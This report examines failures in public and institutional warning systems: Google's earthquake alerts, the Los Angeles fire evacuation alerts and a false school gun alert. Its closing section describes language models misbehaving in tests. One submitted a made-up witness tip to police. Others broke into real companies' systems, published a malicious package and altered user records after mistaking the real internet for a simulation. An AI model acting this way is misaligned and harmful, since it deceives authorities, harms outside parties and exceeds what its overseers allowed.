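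That figure is for the quiet alert. About 8 million people experienced shaking of intensity V or more, the level that calls for a Take Action alert. Only 117,000 of them, about 1%, could have received that alert, and it would have reached them 7 to 18 seconds after the shaking arrived. Most had already received the quiet alert, which would have been much less useful at 4:17 in the morning than at 12:49 in the afternoon.

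The loud alert failed almost completely even though the estimated magnitude was nearly right, so the problem may lie in the alert threshold as well as in the estimate. Marcou and colleagues' simulation of the 2023 earthquake supports this. With a threshold of III or IV, practically everyone who experienced very strong shaking got a warning. With a threshold of V, 52% of the people at intensity VII got no warning, and no one in Antakya got one. Google could lower the threshold for the loud alert, but that would wake many people for shaking they would hardly feel.

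Google's accounts of the Marmara earthquake also differ. Stogaitis wrote in 2025 that the first alert took 8 seconds and that the system delivered over 11 million alerts. The two accounts may measure different things, but nobody outside Google can tell without the logs.

The most hopeful evidence comes from Venezuela, where earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 killed more than 2,000 people in June 2026. Within about two weeks, Simon (2026), in *The smartphone system that detected seismic activity and saved lives in Venezuela*, reported 11.4 million alerts, of which 1.4 million told people to take action. That is far more than the 469 sent in Turkey, and the figures were published much sooner. But the article appeared in a publication of Harvard, where Mousavi teaches, and it does not say how many people should have received the take-action alert, so we don't know what share of them the system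 missed.

Even less information is available about Google's alerts for the deadly March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar. Google had not answered the BBC's question about that earthquake by July 2025, and The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed* reported that the company had released no data. It is unclear whether it has released any since.

### Who could have demanded the records

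Turkey had no national earthquake warning system for the public, so no Turkish agency had its own record of warnings to compare with Google's. Turkey's parliament, the TBMM, held hearings on the earthquakes and listed the head of the telecommunications regulator on the program. No Turkish authority is known to have asked Google for its logs. Even in the United States, the FCC's 24-hour reporting rule would not have applied, because it covers neither Google nor missed alerts.

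Brazil reacted faster to a false alert. At about 2:20 a.m. on 14 February 2025, Android phones in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro warned of an earthquake off the coast. Agência Brasil's *National Observatory sees no sign of earthquake announced by Google* (2025) reported that Brazil's public seismic network had recorded nothing, although its instruments can register tremors below magnitude 2. Google switched off its alerts in Brazil and apologized. Brasil de Fato (2025) reported that the telecommunications regulator, Anatel, opened a proceeding the same day, but its outcome is unclear. The geophysicist Aderson Nascimento complained that nobody had access to Google's data or algorithm.

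The Brazilian seismologists could show that the alert was false because they had their own instruments. Turkish seismologists also had excellent instruments, but seismometers cannot measure how many phones failed to receive a warning. The BBC had to look for recipients city by city, and even hundreds of interviews could not show whether the system had sent nothing or had sent half a million quiet alerts to sleeping people.

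Google responds that its service supplements official warning systems and does not replace them. That fairly describes its service in California, where it passes on ShakeAlert's warnings, but Turkey had no official system to supplement. Simon reports that only seven countries have government-run systems, so at least 91 of the 98 countries where Google had delivered alerts by 2025 had none. The company has also called its service a "global safety net." Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, worries that governments may decide not to build their own systems because Google already has one.

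Google has a reasonable objection to heavier obligations. It provides the service free, in places that usually have no other warning, and can withdraw it, as it did in Brazil. A government that demanded the source code or threatened damages for every missed alert might leave its people worse off. Reporting how many alerts of each kind Google sent, and what magnitude the software had estimated, would be a much smaller burden.

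## Late and mistaken evacuation alerts in the Los Angeles fires of 2025

At least half a dozen official inquiries have examined the fires that broke out around Los Angeles on 7 January 2025, whereas no outsider is known to have seen Google's logs from the Turkish earthquakes. The fires killed 31 people and destroyed about 16,000 buildings. People made all the important decisions about whom to evacuate, using software for the maps and messages. The alerts went wrong in two unrelated ways. Some neighborhoods got the order to leave very late or never got it on their phones. Then on 9 January, nearly ten million people received an evacuation warning meant for a few communities at the county's western edge.

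### From a fire commander to a phone

LA County (2025) explained in a letter to Congress that it uses two programs from Genasys. The first, EVAC, is a map that divides the county into named zones, so that firefighters, deputies and neighboring cities can all use the same name for an area. The county bought EVAC after the Woolsey Fire of 2018. The second, ALERT, sends the messages.

Firefighters and deputies in the field use the map to tell their commanders which zones may be in danger, and the commanders decide which to evacuate. Normally the commanders radio the request to dispatchers, who pass it to a watch center that the county's Office of Emergency Management staffs around the clock. In a large emergency, the county opens an operations center and sends a representative to sit with the commanders and relay their requests directly. The operations center had opened at 7 a.m. on 7 January.

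Staff at the center write the message, select its target zones in ALERT and send it. The software passes the text and a polygon outlining the target area to the federal gateway. Before the county had zone maps, staff drew each area by hand and moved files between several systems, a process the county described as slow and prone to errors. Neither program judged how dangerous the fire was or proposed whom to evacuate.

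### Late and missing orders

The California State Auditor published a roughly 200-page report on 1 December 2026, according to CBS News' *California audit finds gaps in emergency alerts during Eaton and Palisades fires*. The auditors examined evacuation orders, which tell people to leave at once. (An evacuation warning tells them to get ready.) For each zone, they checked whether a Wireless Emergency Alert (WEA) had announced the order and how close the fire was by then. MyNewsLA's *Audit Finds Delayed Alerts in Palisades, Eaton Fires* (2026) reports the results.

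| | Palisades Fire | Eaton Fire |
|---|---|---|
| No WEA for the evacuation order | 3 zones | 1 zone |
| WEA only when the fire was within half a mile | 5 zones | 9 groups of zones, some of which the fire had already reached |
| Deaths in the whole fire | 12 | 19 |
| Deaths where the WEA was late or missing | 7 | 19, all in the 9 groups |

Of the 31 people who died, 26 were in places where the alert was late or missing. The auditors said they had not established that the alerts caused or contributed to any death, and these figures are not enough to establish it. Alerts are most likely to be late where a fire moves fastest, and those places are the deadliest regardless of the alerts. The number of deaths in those places also depends on how many people lived there. If 80% of the people in the fires' path did, about 25 of the 31 deaths would have occurred there even if the alerts made no difference.

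An auditor would also have to find out whether each person's phone was working, whether they had heard another warning and whether they could have left without help. Most of those who died were over 50 or had potential disabilities, so some may have needed help leaving more than they needed an alert. The auditors recommended more targeted help for such people.

Half a mile is also an imperfect measure, because people need time to leave, and the time that distance gives them depends on the fire's speed. A fire advancing at 2 miles per hour covers half a mile in 15 minutes, and one advancing at 6 miles per hour covers it in 5. But the auditors had little else to judge the county by. They could compare the Los Angeles Fire Department's decision to leave 28 available engines unstaffed before the Palisades Fire with the department's own staffing criteria, and they found that it had acted on perceived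 financial constraints instead. The county's evacuation policies contained no such criteria. An earlier review had found the county's practices "outdated, unclear and contradictory", according to LAist's *LA County report on Eaton and Palisades fires finds failings*.

### Where the time went

An alert can be late because nobody sees the fire coming, because commanders hesitate, or because their decision takes too long to reach the public. The auditors found that difficulty seeing the fire coming played a part. The fire spread quickly, the winds were severe, and officials could not see from the air which areas were at risk. Aircraft could operate for only the first 30 minutes of the Eaton Fire, according to an LA County extract from the earlier review.

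Sources disagree more sharply about how long decisions took to reach the public. Genasys wrote in a public statement that alerts in previous wildfires went out an average of 40 to 60 minutes after first responders requested them, and that its software cut this to 6 minutes in Los Angeles, which "likely saved hundreds of lives". But WBHM's *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* reports that the same earlier review found the process of getting evacuation decisions to the public slow and convoluted, with leaders from several departments involved.

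Both could be right if they measured from different moments. Software can time a request only after someone enters it, which happens after the radio call and the discussion at the command post. An average can also hide the alerts that matter most. If 40 alerts took 6 minutes on average, 38 could have taken 3 minutes each and the other two more than an hour each. A list of every request and alert, with times, would settle the question, but Genasys gave only averages. Its claim about lives saved is even weaker because it depends on how many people would have stayed home without the faster alerts.

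The county signed an expanded contract with Genasys only in November 2024, and just four staff members were trained on the software when the fires began. That may have slowed some alerts, but it does not seem to have caused the mistake on 9 January.

### The warning to ten million people

At 3:56 p.m. that day, staff sent an evacuation warning for the Kenneth Fire, which threatened Calabasas, Agoura Hills and part of the San Fernando Valley, but the warning went to the whole county. Recipients read that a warning "has been issued for your area," but the text, which Office of Congressman Robert Garcia (2025) reproduced in a letter to Genasys, did not identify a place, fire or time. Most recipients had been watching neighborhoods burn for two days and had no reason to doubt the warning.

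The county canceled the alert after 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a correction about 20 minutes after the alert. This was faster than in Hawaii, but again the cancellation could not remove the alert from phones that already had it. Genasys told its customers that a "retraction" had gone out within three minutes, which makes the cancellation sound like the correction.

Over the following days, phones kept receiving old alerts, including some from other agencies. 6abc's *Newly released emails shed new light on emergency alerts confusion* quotes an official who wrote "Currently we have no active alerts" in a message asking for help. Anyone checking only the county's system would have concluded that the alerts had stopped. The official also wrote that all efforts to control the error had failed. The county first heard that cell towers were sending stored messages as their power came back.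 Congressional investigators later rejected that explanation and blamed overloaded networks, long alert durations and the lack of a unique identifier on each message.

### Competing explanations of the false alert

On 10 January the county announced that its operations center had sent a correctly targeted alert and that the error occurred afterwards. Genasys traced the problem to version 2 of ALERT's user interface but could not reproduce it.

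Fourteen members of Congress from the Los Angeles area, led by Robert Garcia, questioned the county, the vendor Genasys and two federal agencies, and published a report in May 2025. *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report* (2025), from Garcia's office, blames a software failure. The polygon never reached the federal channel for wireless alerts, which Genasys believed was due to a network disruption, and the software gave staff no warning that it was missing. The report itself was more cautious, and Insurance Journal quotes it as saying only what "is believed" to have caused the alert. The report also found that county staff had coded the message correctly.

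Genasys replied, "This wasn't a software failure." It blamed a connectivity breakdown and pointed out that the same warning had gone to the right area on every other channel.

The two explanations Genasys gave are compatible, since an interface might fail to save a polygon when its connection drops. The dropped connection was a malfunction, but the software was also badly designed, because it sent a warning to ten million people when the map was missing. Networks often fail in a disaster, and a company that sells emergency software should expect it.

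If the software had refused to send any alert without a polygon, the people near the Kenneth Fire might have received no warning. The software should instead stop and ask the operator, and it now warns the user when an alert is about to go to the whole county. This is better than the generic question in Hawaii's software because it shows the operator what is wrong.

If the polygon disappeared after the operator pressed send, a question asked beforehand would have come too early to catch the January error. Genasys also wrote that it had added checks that the targeting data match across channels before any alert goes out, and that its changes went live within 48 hours. Engineers could test these safeguards by deleting a polygon on purpose, without reproducing the original fault. The county used the state's alerting system until 30 January, when it returned to ALERT after Genasys itself had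 done the required testing.

### The vendor's records

Three records could probably show where the polygon was lost: a log of what the operator selected, Genasys's log of what its servers sent, and the federal gateway's copy of what arrived. Garcia and colleagues asked Genasys eight questions about training, the status of its investigation, and whether a second person had to check an alert's target, but they did not ask for logs. As members of the House minority, they could not have issued a subpoena on their own.

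The public explanation of why the polygon went missing comes from Genasys, the vendor. It may be correct, but Genasys had an obvious interest in blaming the network, and the county, which had to answer for the alert, could add little to what Genasys had told it. The county wrote in its letter that it knew of no obvious anomaly on the operator's screen before the message went out.

Federal certification might have caught the weakness earlier. After Hawaii's false missile alert, Congress required FEMA to set minimum standards for the governments that use its alerting system. Five years later, according to Garcia's office, FEMA still had not fully set up programs to certify users and software companies. The office also recommended that the FCC measure the reliability, accuracy and speed of Wireless Emergency Alerts.

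Another of its recommendations, a map showing recipients where they are in relation to the emergency, would have helped less on 9 January. The map would presumably have used the same targeting data, and with no polygon it might have shown the entire county in danger. The FCC has required phone companies to add such maps by December 2026.

### The review the county commissioned

In February 2025 the county chose McChrystal Group, a consulting firm, to review its evacuation policies and alert systems. The county described the review as independent (*McChrystal Group Selected to Conduct After-Action Review*, LA County, 2025). The firm's report, released in September, found unclear authority over evacuations and an emergency office whose staffing was "fundamentally inadequate", according to a summary by LA County (2025). It did not find a "single point of failure".

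That conclusion is probably right about the disaster as a whole. The Fire Safety Research Institute reached a similar one in October 2026, in a review of more than 700 pages that the governor had commissioned. *No single failure explains the devastation of the LA fires, report finds* (Becker, 2026) describes a system not designed for a fire driven by such winds. *State Investigation Affirms Failures of LA City, County Response* (MyNewsLA, 2026) stresses city and county agencies' failures to plan, communicate and respond. But a resident wants to know why one zone got its order late, and that may well have a single cause, such as a request that nobody relayed.

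The review did not answer that question for west Altadena, where the delays drew the most criticism. FireRescue1 reports that Cova, an evacuation expert, accepted that conditions on the night of 7 January were dire but did not think they excused unclear policies or a lack of training. LA County's *Eaton & Palisades Fires After-Action Reviews and Reports* says such a review is meant "not to investigate or assign blame". The county's lawyers also hired the firm. This arrangement can let a client keep a consultant's working papers confidential, but it is unclear whether the county has used it that way.

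McChrystal Group also missed some of the evidence. A member of the county fire department's field staff recalled suggesting, shortly before midnight on 7 January, evacuation orders for all the Altadena foothills as far as La Cañada. Staff at the command post did not recall this. In a later investigation, another firm, Citygate Associates, found text messages from that night, and McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) amended the account.

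The call took place at 11:23 p.m. In texts at 11:30 and 11:32, field staff asked for the evacuation of two zones "all along the foothill", both of which had already received orders. The texts did not mention Altadena or La Cañada. This weakens the field staff's account, because someone who had just asked for a much larger evacuation would probably have repeated the request in writing, but it does not disprove it, since nobody has produced a recording of the call. McChrystal Group changed none of its findings, but it did not have these texts when it published two conflicting memories of a possible request to evacuate a town.

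The review also left out the false alert. KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency* found that its 130 pages mention neither the error nor the investigation into it. McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025) covers 31 December to 23 January, which includes the date of the error, but limits its scope to the areas of the Eaton and Palisades fires. The Kenneth Fire was outside those areas. That limit is a weak reason for the omission, since the false warning reached phones in both areas and the review covered county alert systems. When Congress asked about the error in February, the county referred to the upcoming McChrystal review in its answer.

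The California State Auditor had a stronger position because state law gives the office access to local agencies' records and the county did not choose the auditor. The audit scope in the office's *Los Angeles Fires* covers whether authorities notified residents in time but does not mention alerting software or its vendor. California's attorney general has also opened an investigation into the county's response.

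### Reviews that nobody finished

The Los Angeles fires have had an unusual number of reviews, and LA Local's *Audit finds delayed response in 2025 LA fires* (2026) notes that the State Auditor's findings resemble those of earlier reports. Most other disasters in California have had much less attention. The state's emergency office, Cal OES, must complete an after-action report when a governor proclaims a disaster. LAist found that since 2017 it had completed six of the more than 100 reports due, with another 18 in progress.

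During the delay, logs may be deleted, staff leave, and memories fade, as the dispute over a call in Altadena showed within months. Missing reports also make recurring problems harder to spot. LAist compared the reviews of the Woolsey and Eaton fires and found some of the same problems in both.

LA County (2025) published a table of its progress on the McChrystal recommendations in December 2025, and Nicchitta (2026) sent the county's supervisors another update, *Implementing After Action Report Recommendations*, in August 2026. Both are the county's reports on its own work, so they show what it says it has done but not whether alerts now arrive sooner.

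### If software had chosen the zones

The State Auditor's half-mile measure would work as well for an automated system, because it depends only on where the fire was and when phones received the alert. Some of the other audit work would be easier. If software had proposed evacuation zones on the night of 7 January, its log could have listed each proposal, the time, and whether a commander accepted it, which would have made the dispute over the 11:23 call much shorter. Unlike a commander's decisions, the software's could also be rerun on that night's data with a lower alert threshold, so an auditor could count how many zones would have received an earlier order and how many would have been evacuated unnecessarily.

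The log would have to preserve the information available to the system at the time. Auditors can now reconstruct where the fire was at each hour, but with aircraft grounded, software might have had almost as little information as the commanders. If auditors used only the reconstruction to judge the system, they could find it negligent for missing a fire front that was absent from its sensor data.

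Auditors could find it harder to get evidence about an automated system than about people. A county can order its employees to answer questions and can collect messages from their work phones, but it may have no such power over a vendor. After 9 January, Los Angeles County was relying on Genasys to explain an alert that had gone out in the county's name.

Human approval, the subject of a failed California bill, would not have prevented that false alert, because staff had approved a correctly targeted message. The system lacked a later check to compare the outgoing message with the approved one before it reached the phone companies, and to hold it if the two differed. NORAD added a similar comparison to its missile warnings after the false alarms of 1980.

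## The false gun alert at a Baltimore County school, 2025

Reviewers recognized that a gun alert at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was false and canceled it within two minutes. Armed police still arrived 17 minutes later. In Los Angeles, county staff had similarly approved a correctly targeted warning that then went to the wrong people.

The alert came from Gun Detect, a program that the Virginia company Omnilert sells to schools, hospitals and businesses. Its alerts go to officials rather than the public, but they pass through much the same stages as a public warning.

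### From the camera to the police

Gun Detect searches footage from existing security cameras for objects that look like firearms. If the estimated likelihood of a threat reaches a set threshold, Omnilert's staff review the image before passing it to the school system (Matthews, *What is Omnilalert?*, 2026). The school system's safety department then either validates the alert and calls the police, or cancels it, after which nobody should do anything more. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes" (Baltimore County Public Schools, *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*, 2025). The update also gives the official timeline.

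On 20 October 2025, four students were waiting outside Kenwood for a ride home from football practice. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had a bag of Doritos. At 7:04 p.m. Omnilert sent an alert. By 7:06 two school safety officials and a facilitator from the county police department had reviewed and canceled it.

At 7:17 the principal, who had seen the original alert, reported it to the school's resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because school hours were over, the resource officer called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

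What happened next is partly in dispute. The students sued in November 2026, and no court has tested their claims. They allege that at least six police cars pulled up, several officers had drawn their guns, and officers made all four of them kneel, then handcuffed and searched them. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) retells their account, in which an officer then remarked, "It's the Omnilert." According to Particle News, the police department said that officers had handcuffed and searched Allen and found no gun, and it called the response appropriate for the information they had.

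The students also allege that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the footage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026). That would help explain why the cancellation was not passed on. Omnilert's notifications can show an alert's status, but a screenshot stays the same after someone cancels the alert. The tsunami test of May 2018 lost its test code in a similar way.

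### Who received the cancellation

Fifteen people received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department, according to a November 2025 report by Maryland's Inspector General for Education that The Baltimore Banner quotes at length. A cancellation text followed, but the inspector general found that someone zooming in on the image on a phone could overlook it. The principal told investigators about opening the video, enlarging the image, trying to reach safety staff, and noticing the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the school grounds.

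| Who | How they got the alert | Whether they got the cancellation | Their role |
|---|---|---|---|
| School safety department | From Omnilert | Issued it | Validates or cancels alerts; calls the police about valid ones |
| Police facilitator | From Omnilert | Took part in the decision | Helped review the alert; power to recall officers unclear |
| Principal | By text message | By text message, but noticed it too late | Receives alerts for awareness |
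| School resource officer | From the principal | Unclear | Passed the report to the precinct |
| Officers who responded | As a report of a person with a weapon | Had not seen it, by the students' account | Answered the call |

No one on this list clearly had both the knowledge and the authority to call off the response. The safety department could cancel an alert but not a police call. The inspector general found that the schools lose control of an alert once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The police could presumably have recalled their own officers, and their facilitator had known since 7:06 that there was no gun. But there is no sign that anyone told the facilitator about the principal's report.

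A dispatcher could have phoned the safety department during the six minutes between that report and the first officer's arrival. The officers could have kept driving during the call, so checking would not have delayed them if the gun had been real.

Forbidding principals to call the police about a canceled alert would be a worse remedy, because reviewers can cancel an alert about a real threat by mistake, and someone in the building may know more than the reviewers do. But a principal has to know about a cancellation before disagreeing with it, and should tell the police that the alert was canceled.

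### What the inspector general could examine

The inspector general's independent state office, created by a 2019 law, opened the investigation after several complaints. Some alleged that the software was ineffective, and others that its algorithm singled out disadvantaged students and students of color.

The Maryland General Assembly's *Analysis of the FY 2027 Maryland Executive Budget* (2026) describes the office's remit as matters related to school boards, public schools, state-funded private schools and two state education bodies. The description does not mention police departments or vendors. Omnilert's contract with the schools was within that remit, but it is unclear whether the office had the power to force the company to hand over its own logs, or whether the office tried to do so.

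Its findings drew on the principal's account, the image, the list of recipients, spending on the contract and two years of alert counts. They also include the share of detections that Omnilert filtered out, which presumably came from Omnilert because the schools never saw those detections.

The office gave the school system until 9 January 2026 to answer in writing, and the system promptly said it would adopt the recommendations. Such deadlines may have little force, however. The Maryland Office of the Inspector General for Education asked the Prince George's County schools to respond to another report by 21 November 2025, and later wrote that it had received no response.

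### Bias, authority and training

The inspector general concluded that Omnilert "did not show any bias" because the software analyzes moving objects and does not consider a person's race or gender. That reasoning is weak because a detector that receives no information about race can still make more mistakes about some people than others, for example if its training images showed dark-skinned hands less often or less clearly. One incident could not establish whether the system was biased. The direct test would be to compare false alerts across groups of students, allowing for how often each group appears on camera. The system had sent thousands of alerts since 2023, so there was data to examine.

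Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, told The Baltimore Banner that he still thought race had played a part, and asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students. Testing the software would not answer that question, because the principal made that decision after the software sent its alert.

The inspector general also rejected the popular story that the software mistook a bag of chips for a gun. According to the report, the position and angle of Allen's hand triggered the alert, along with an unidentified object sticking out slightly beyond his fingers. An Omnilert spokesperson instead cited the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The two explanations overlap, and they matter to an engineer fixing the detector, but the alert was false in either case.

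Under the school system's procedure, only the safety department was supposed to decide whether an alert went to the police. But Matthews reports that investigators found weaknesses that let staff pass canceled alerts to the police as possible live threats. The procedure had no step that would have caught the principal's mistake.

Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police* says the principal was apparently never trained on the system, but the passages that The Baltimore Banner quotes support a weaker claim. School officials told investigators that principals had received in-person training before the system went live. The investigators received no attendance logs, so they could not confirm this, and it is unclear whether this principal attended. They also found that nobody had received individual training. Without the logs, the school system could not prove who had learned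 to use a system that can lead to an armed police response.

The inspector general recommended that the school system reconsider how many people receive alerts, that staff view them in Omnilert's app instead of in text messages, and that school executives and police train together twice a year. The app would help if it kept the image and its current status on one screen. Alerting fewer people would help too. If 15 people each independently had a 1% chance of overlooking a cancellation, the chance that at least one would overlook it would be 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%. With five recipients, it would be about 5%. But neither change would get the cancellation to a patrol officer who had only heard a report from the precinct.

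### How often the alerts are wrong

According to Matthews, the inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded to the schools between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. So for every 10,000 objects flagged, about 400 reached the schools and fewer than 4 required such a call. The students cite the inspector general for their claim that more than 99% of Omnilert's alerts in the county's schools were false positives, but the findings were narrower. The forwarded alerts that didn't require a police call were not all plain errors, since some showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

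This many unneeded alerts could still be reasonable under the cost-loss rule, because a false alert that reviewers catch takes them only a minute or two, which is little compared with the value of an early warning of a shooting. But if the cancellation fails to reach someone, armed police may respond to a teenager holding a snack. Well over 99% of the alerts that reached the schools ended without a call to the police, so this system depends on cancellations far more than on calls for help.

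The students also allege that the software gave the image a 90% probability of showing a gun. If the software's scores were accurate, at least nine in ten alerts scored 90% or higher would show real guns. But fewer than 1 in 100 forwarded alerts needed the police, so if the scores were accurate, at most about 1 in 90 forwarded alerts scored that high, unless many of the guns were harmless, such as a police officer's own. Auditors could use a log of past scores to check whether the Kenwood score was an unusual error or whether the software often gives scores that are too high.

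Raising the threshold would reduce false alerts but could make the software miss more guns. Omnilert faces a separate lawsuit over a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, where its system allegedly failed to detect the gunman's pistol. The injured student who sued in May 2026 argues that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and the weapon's visibility limit detection. If no camera had a clear view of the pistol, a lower threshold would not have helped.

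### Replies and later changes

Omnilert said soon after the incident that the image closely resembled a firearm and that the system had worked as designed, because it detected a possible threat and passed it to people for review. This is a mostly fair description of the software. Omnilert's own reviewers forwarded a false alert, but the next group of reviewers was there to catch such mistakes and did so. The failure lay mainly in the design of the overall process, which sent a picture of a supposed gun to 15 people before the school system had checked it, and relied on a second text message to correct any mistake. Nothing suggests that anyone intended to deceive the police.

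The school system said that the inspector general's report "affirms the information we provided" after its internal review. The report does affirm the timeline, but the internal review had not disclosed the missing attendance records. By the end of November 2025, the school system had retrained all administrators, and police staff who work with it had also taken part. Under a change announced in October, principals with concerns are to contact the head of school safety or the head of schools directly. It is unclear whether the school system has since shortened the list of recipients or moved everyone to the app.

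Both agencies also showed Julian Jones, a county councilman, examples where they believed Omnilert had helped prevent harm. They published no details, so outsiders cannot weigh those cases against the false alerts. The AI Incident Database lists another 2025 alert in the county, at Parkville High School. Students were relocated because of that alert, and police then found no threat.

The students are suing Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual school and police officials, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students. The students want damages and an order barring the county and its schools from using Gun Detect or similar systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Omnilert said it was reviewing the suit and was "truly sorry for the fear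 they and their families experienced", Bot Mutiny reports. The school system still stands by the technology, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026).

*Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) quotes one accusation that officials "unleashed this technology on their own students with no standards or protocols" against false alerts. The official timeline contradicts this as worded, because a protocol existed and reviewers had followed it by 7:06. The students' claims about what happened after the cancellation are stronger. Their suit may also uncover records that the inspector general did not have.

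### Tracing cancellations

The school system wrote that nobody took further action in the Omnilert system after 7:06. The software's log would therefore show a false alert that reviewers corrected in two minutes, and an auditor who read only that log would count Kenwood as a success. The dangerous steps happened outside the system, on the principal's phone, in a message to the resource officer and in a call to the precinct.

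To trace a cancellation, an auditor needs a list of everyone who got the alarm, including people who heard it secondhand. The auditor then has to find out when each person received the correction, when they read it and what they did in the meantime. At Kenwood that would require Omnilert's delivery records, the phones of the principal and the resource officer, and the precinct's dispatch log. Those records belong to a vendor, a school system and a police department, and no investigator is known to have combined them all.

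A public warning has too many recipients for such a list, but an operator can log when the correction went out on each channel that carried the alarm. An auditor should measure the delay between the alarm and the correction, which was 38 minutes for phones in Hawaii. Measuring only to the time when officials learned of the error makes the response look much faster. Broadcasters repeat warnings and people share pictures of them, so a correction should identify the original warning clearly enough that someone with only a screenshot can recognize it.

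Operators can also make a lost cancellation less harmful by waiting for a human to check an alert before sending it to anyone else. At Kenwood, the principal would never have seen the alert if the system had held it for the two minutes the reviewers needed. In a real shooting, the same delay could give a principal two fewer minutes to lock the doors. An operator warning of a slow-rising flood could usually wait that long, but ShakeAlert could not.

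## Language models that gave false warnings or took real systems for simulations

The gun detector at Kenwood High School could only flag an object in a picture. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, write text, and developers now give them tools to browse websites, fill in forms and run programs. In 2026 a chatbot drew a wrong hurricane graphic that an official published, and another model sent the police a false witness report. During tests, several models broke into real companies' computers that they mistook for part of the exercise. None of these models was running a public warning system.

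### A chatbot's hurricane graphic

In October 2026 Hurricane Isaias reached the Gulf Coast as a Category 3 storm. A county emergency manager in Alabama published a chatbot-made graphic showing where a "sting jet", a narrow band of very strong wind, might hit the state's coast, but the graphic was meteorologically wrong. Bittle (2026) reports this in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, citing Laura Myers, director of the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety, who heard it from a meteorologist.

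Myers said that the manager was trying to get people to focus on the risk in his county, and that the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do". Nothing suggests that the manager knew the graphic was wrong, so this was not deception. A person approved the graphic, but approval is little protection if the approver can't tell a good forecast from a bad one. A forecaster could have caught the mistake, and a meteorologist did notice it, but only after publication.

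Most emergency agencies do not permit staff to use generative AI, according to Bittle, but Myers and most other experts think state and local staff already use it widely. A ban that staff ignore may be worse for an auditor than permission, because employees who break the rule have a reason to use private accounts, which leave the agency with no record of what they asked or what the chatbot answered. An agency that allowed drafting on official accounts could keep those records.

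Software could help emergency managers write warnings, since they tend to use jargon and leave out information. A drafting tool could have flagged that the warning sent to all of Los Angeles County didn't specify a place, fire or time. It could also speed up corrections like Hawaii's, though a template would do that without the risk of inventing facts. A chatbot offers the biggest advantage over a template in an unusual emergency, such as the Tonga eruption, but that is also when staff have the least information to check its draft against.

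Anyone testing AI-written alerts should measure accuracy separately from clarity, since a graphic like the one in Alabama can be clear and wrong. A fair trial would give trained officers and a model the same hazard data and time limit, then count the errors in place, time and advice. One group of residents would then read the messages without knowing who wrote them, and another would read the same messages labeled as written by AI. If 60% of the first group would leave home but only 54% of the second, labeling the messages would mean 600 fewer people leaving a zone of 10,000. That difference matters where the law requires a label, as European Union rules do for some AI-written text.

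### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic was running an automated test of its model Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages asked the public for information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia.

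The model filled in the police form as if it were a witness. It wrote that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the website gave no description of the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but did not bar it from submitting forms.

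A false statement to murder detectives could waste their time or lead them to suspect an innocent person, so a careful reader of those instructions might have considered it destructive. But Anthropic had also chosen to run the test on live websites instead of copies, much as NORAD had tested on live equipment in 1979.

The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) says that the tip did enter police records and that only the email announcing it went to the spam folder. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and disclosed it publicly 11 days later. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticized the company for taking two months to report it.

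The police had the tip all along, but nothing in it showed that software had written it. Anthropic had a log entry that showed this but did not notice it for ten weeks. Until the company came forward, no outsider could have connected the tip to the log. After that, the police could check the company's account against their own copy of the tip.

Anthropic's report also described Claude models exploiting software flaws on outside servers and bypassing restrictions to access paid data. The company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behavior.

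### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

On 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company's computer. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its public versions, and each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

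Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, downloaded user records and changed some of them. An internal research model tested whether the internet it was using was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete copy. The model got into an outside system, then recognized its mistake and stopped. Anthropic thinks it may have stopped by luck, because it usually continued when researchers replayed the episode.

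An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but the abort command did not work. It tried to give up seven more times and also broke into a system unrelated to the test. A working abort command might have prevented the break-in.

Mythos 5 and the research model described the real internet as a simulation. Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real but wrongly assumed it was part of the exercise.

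### How the models discounted the evidence

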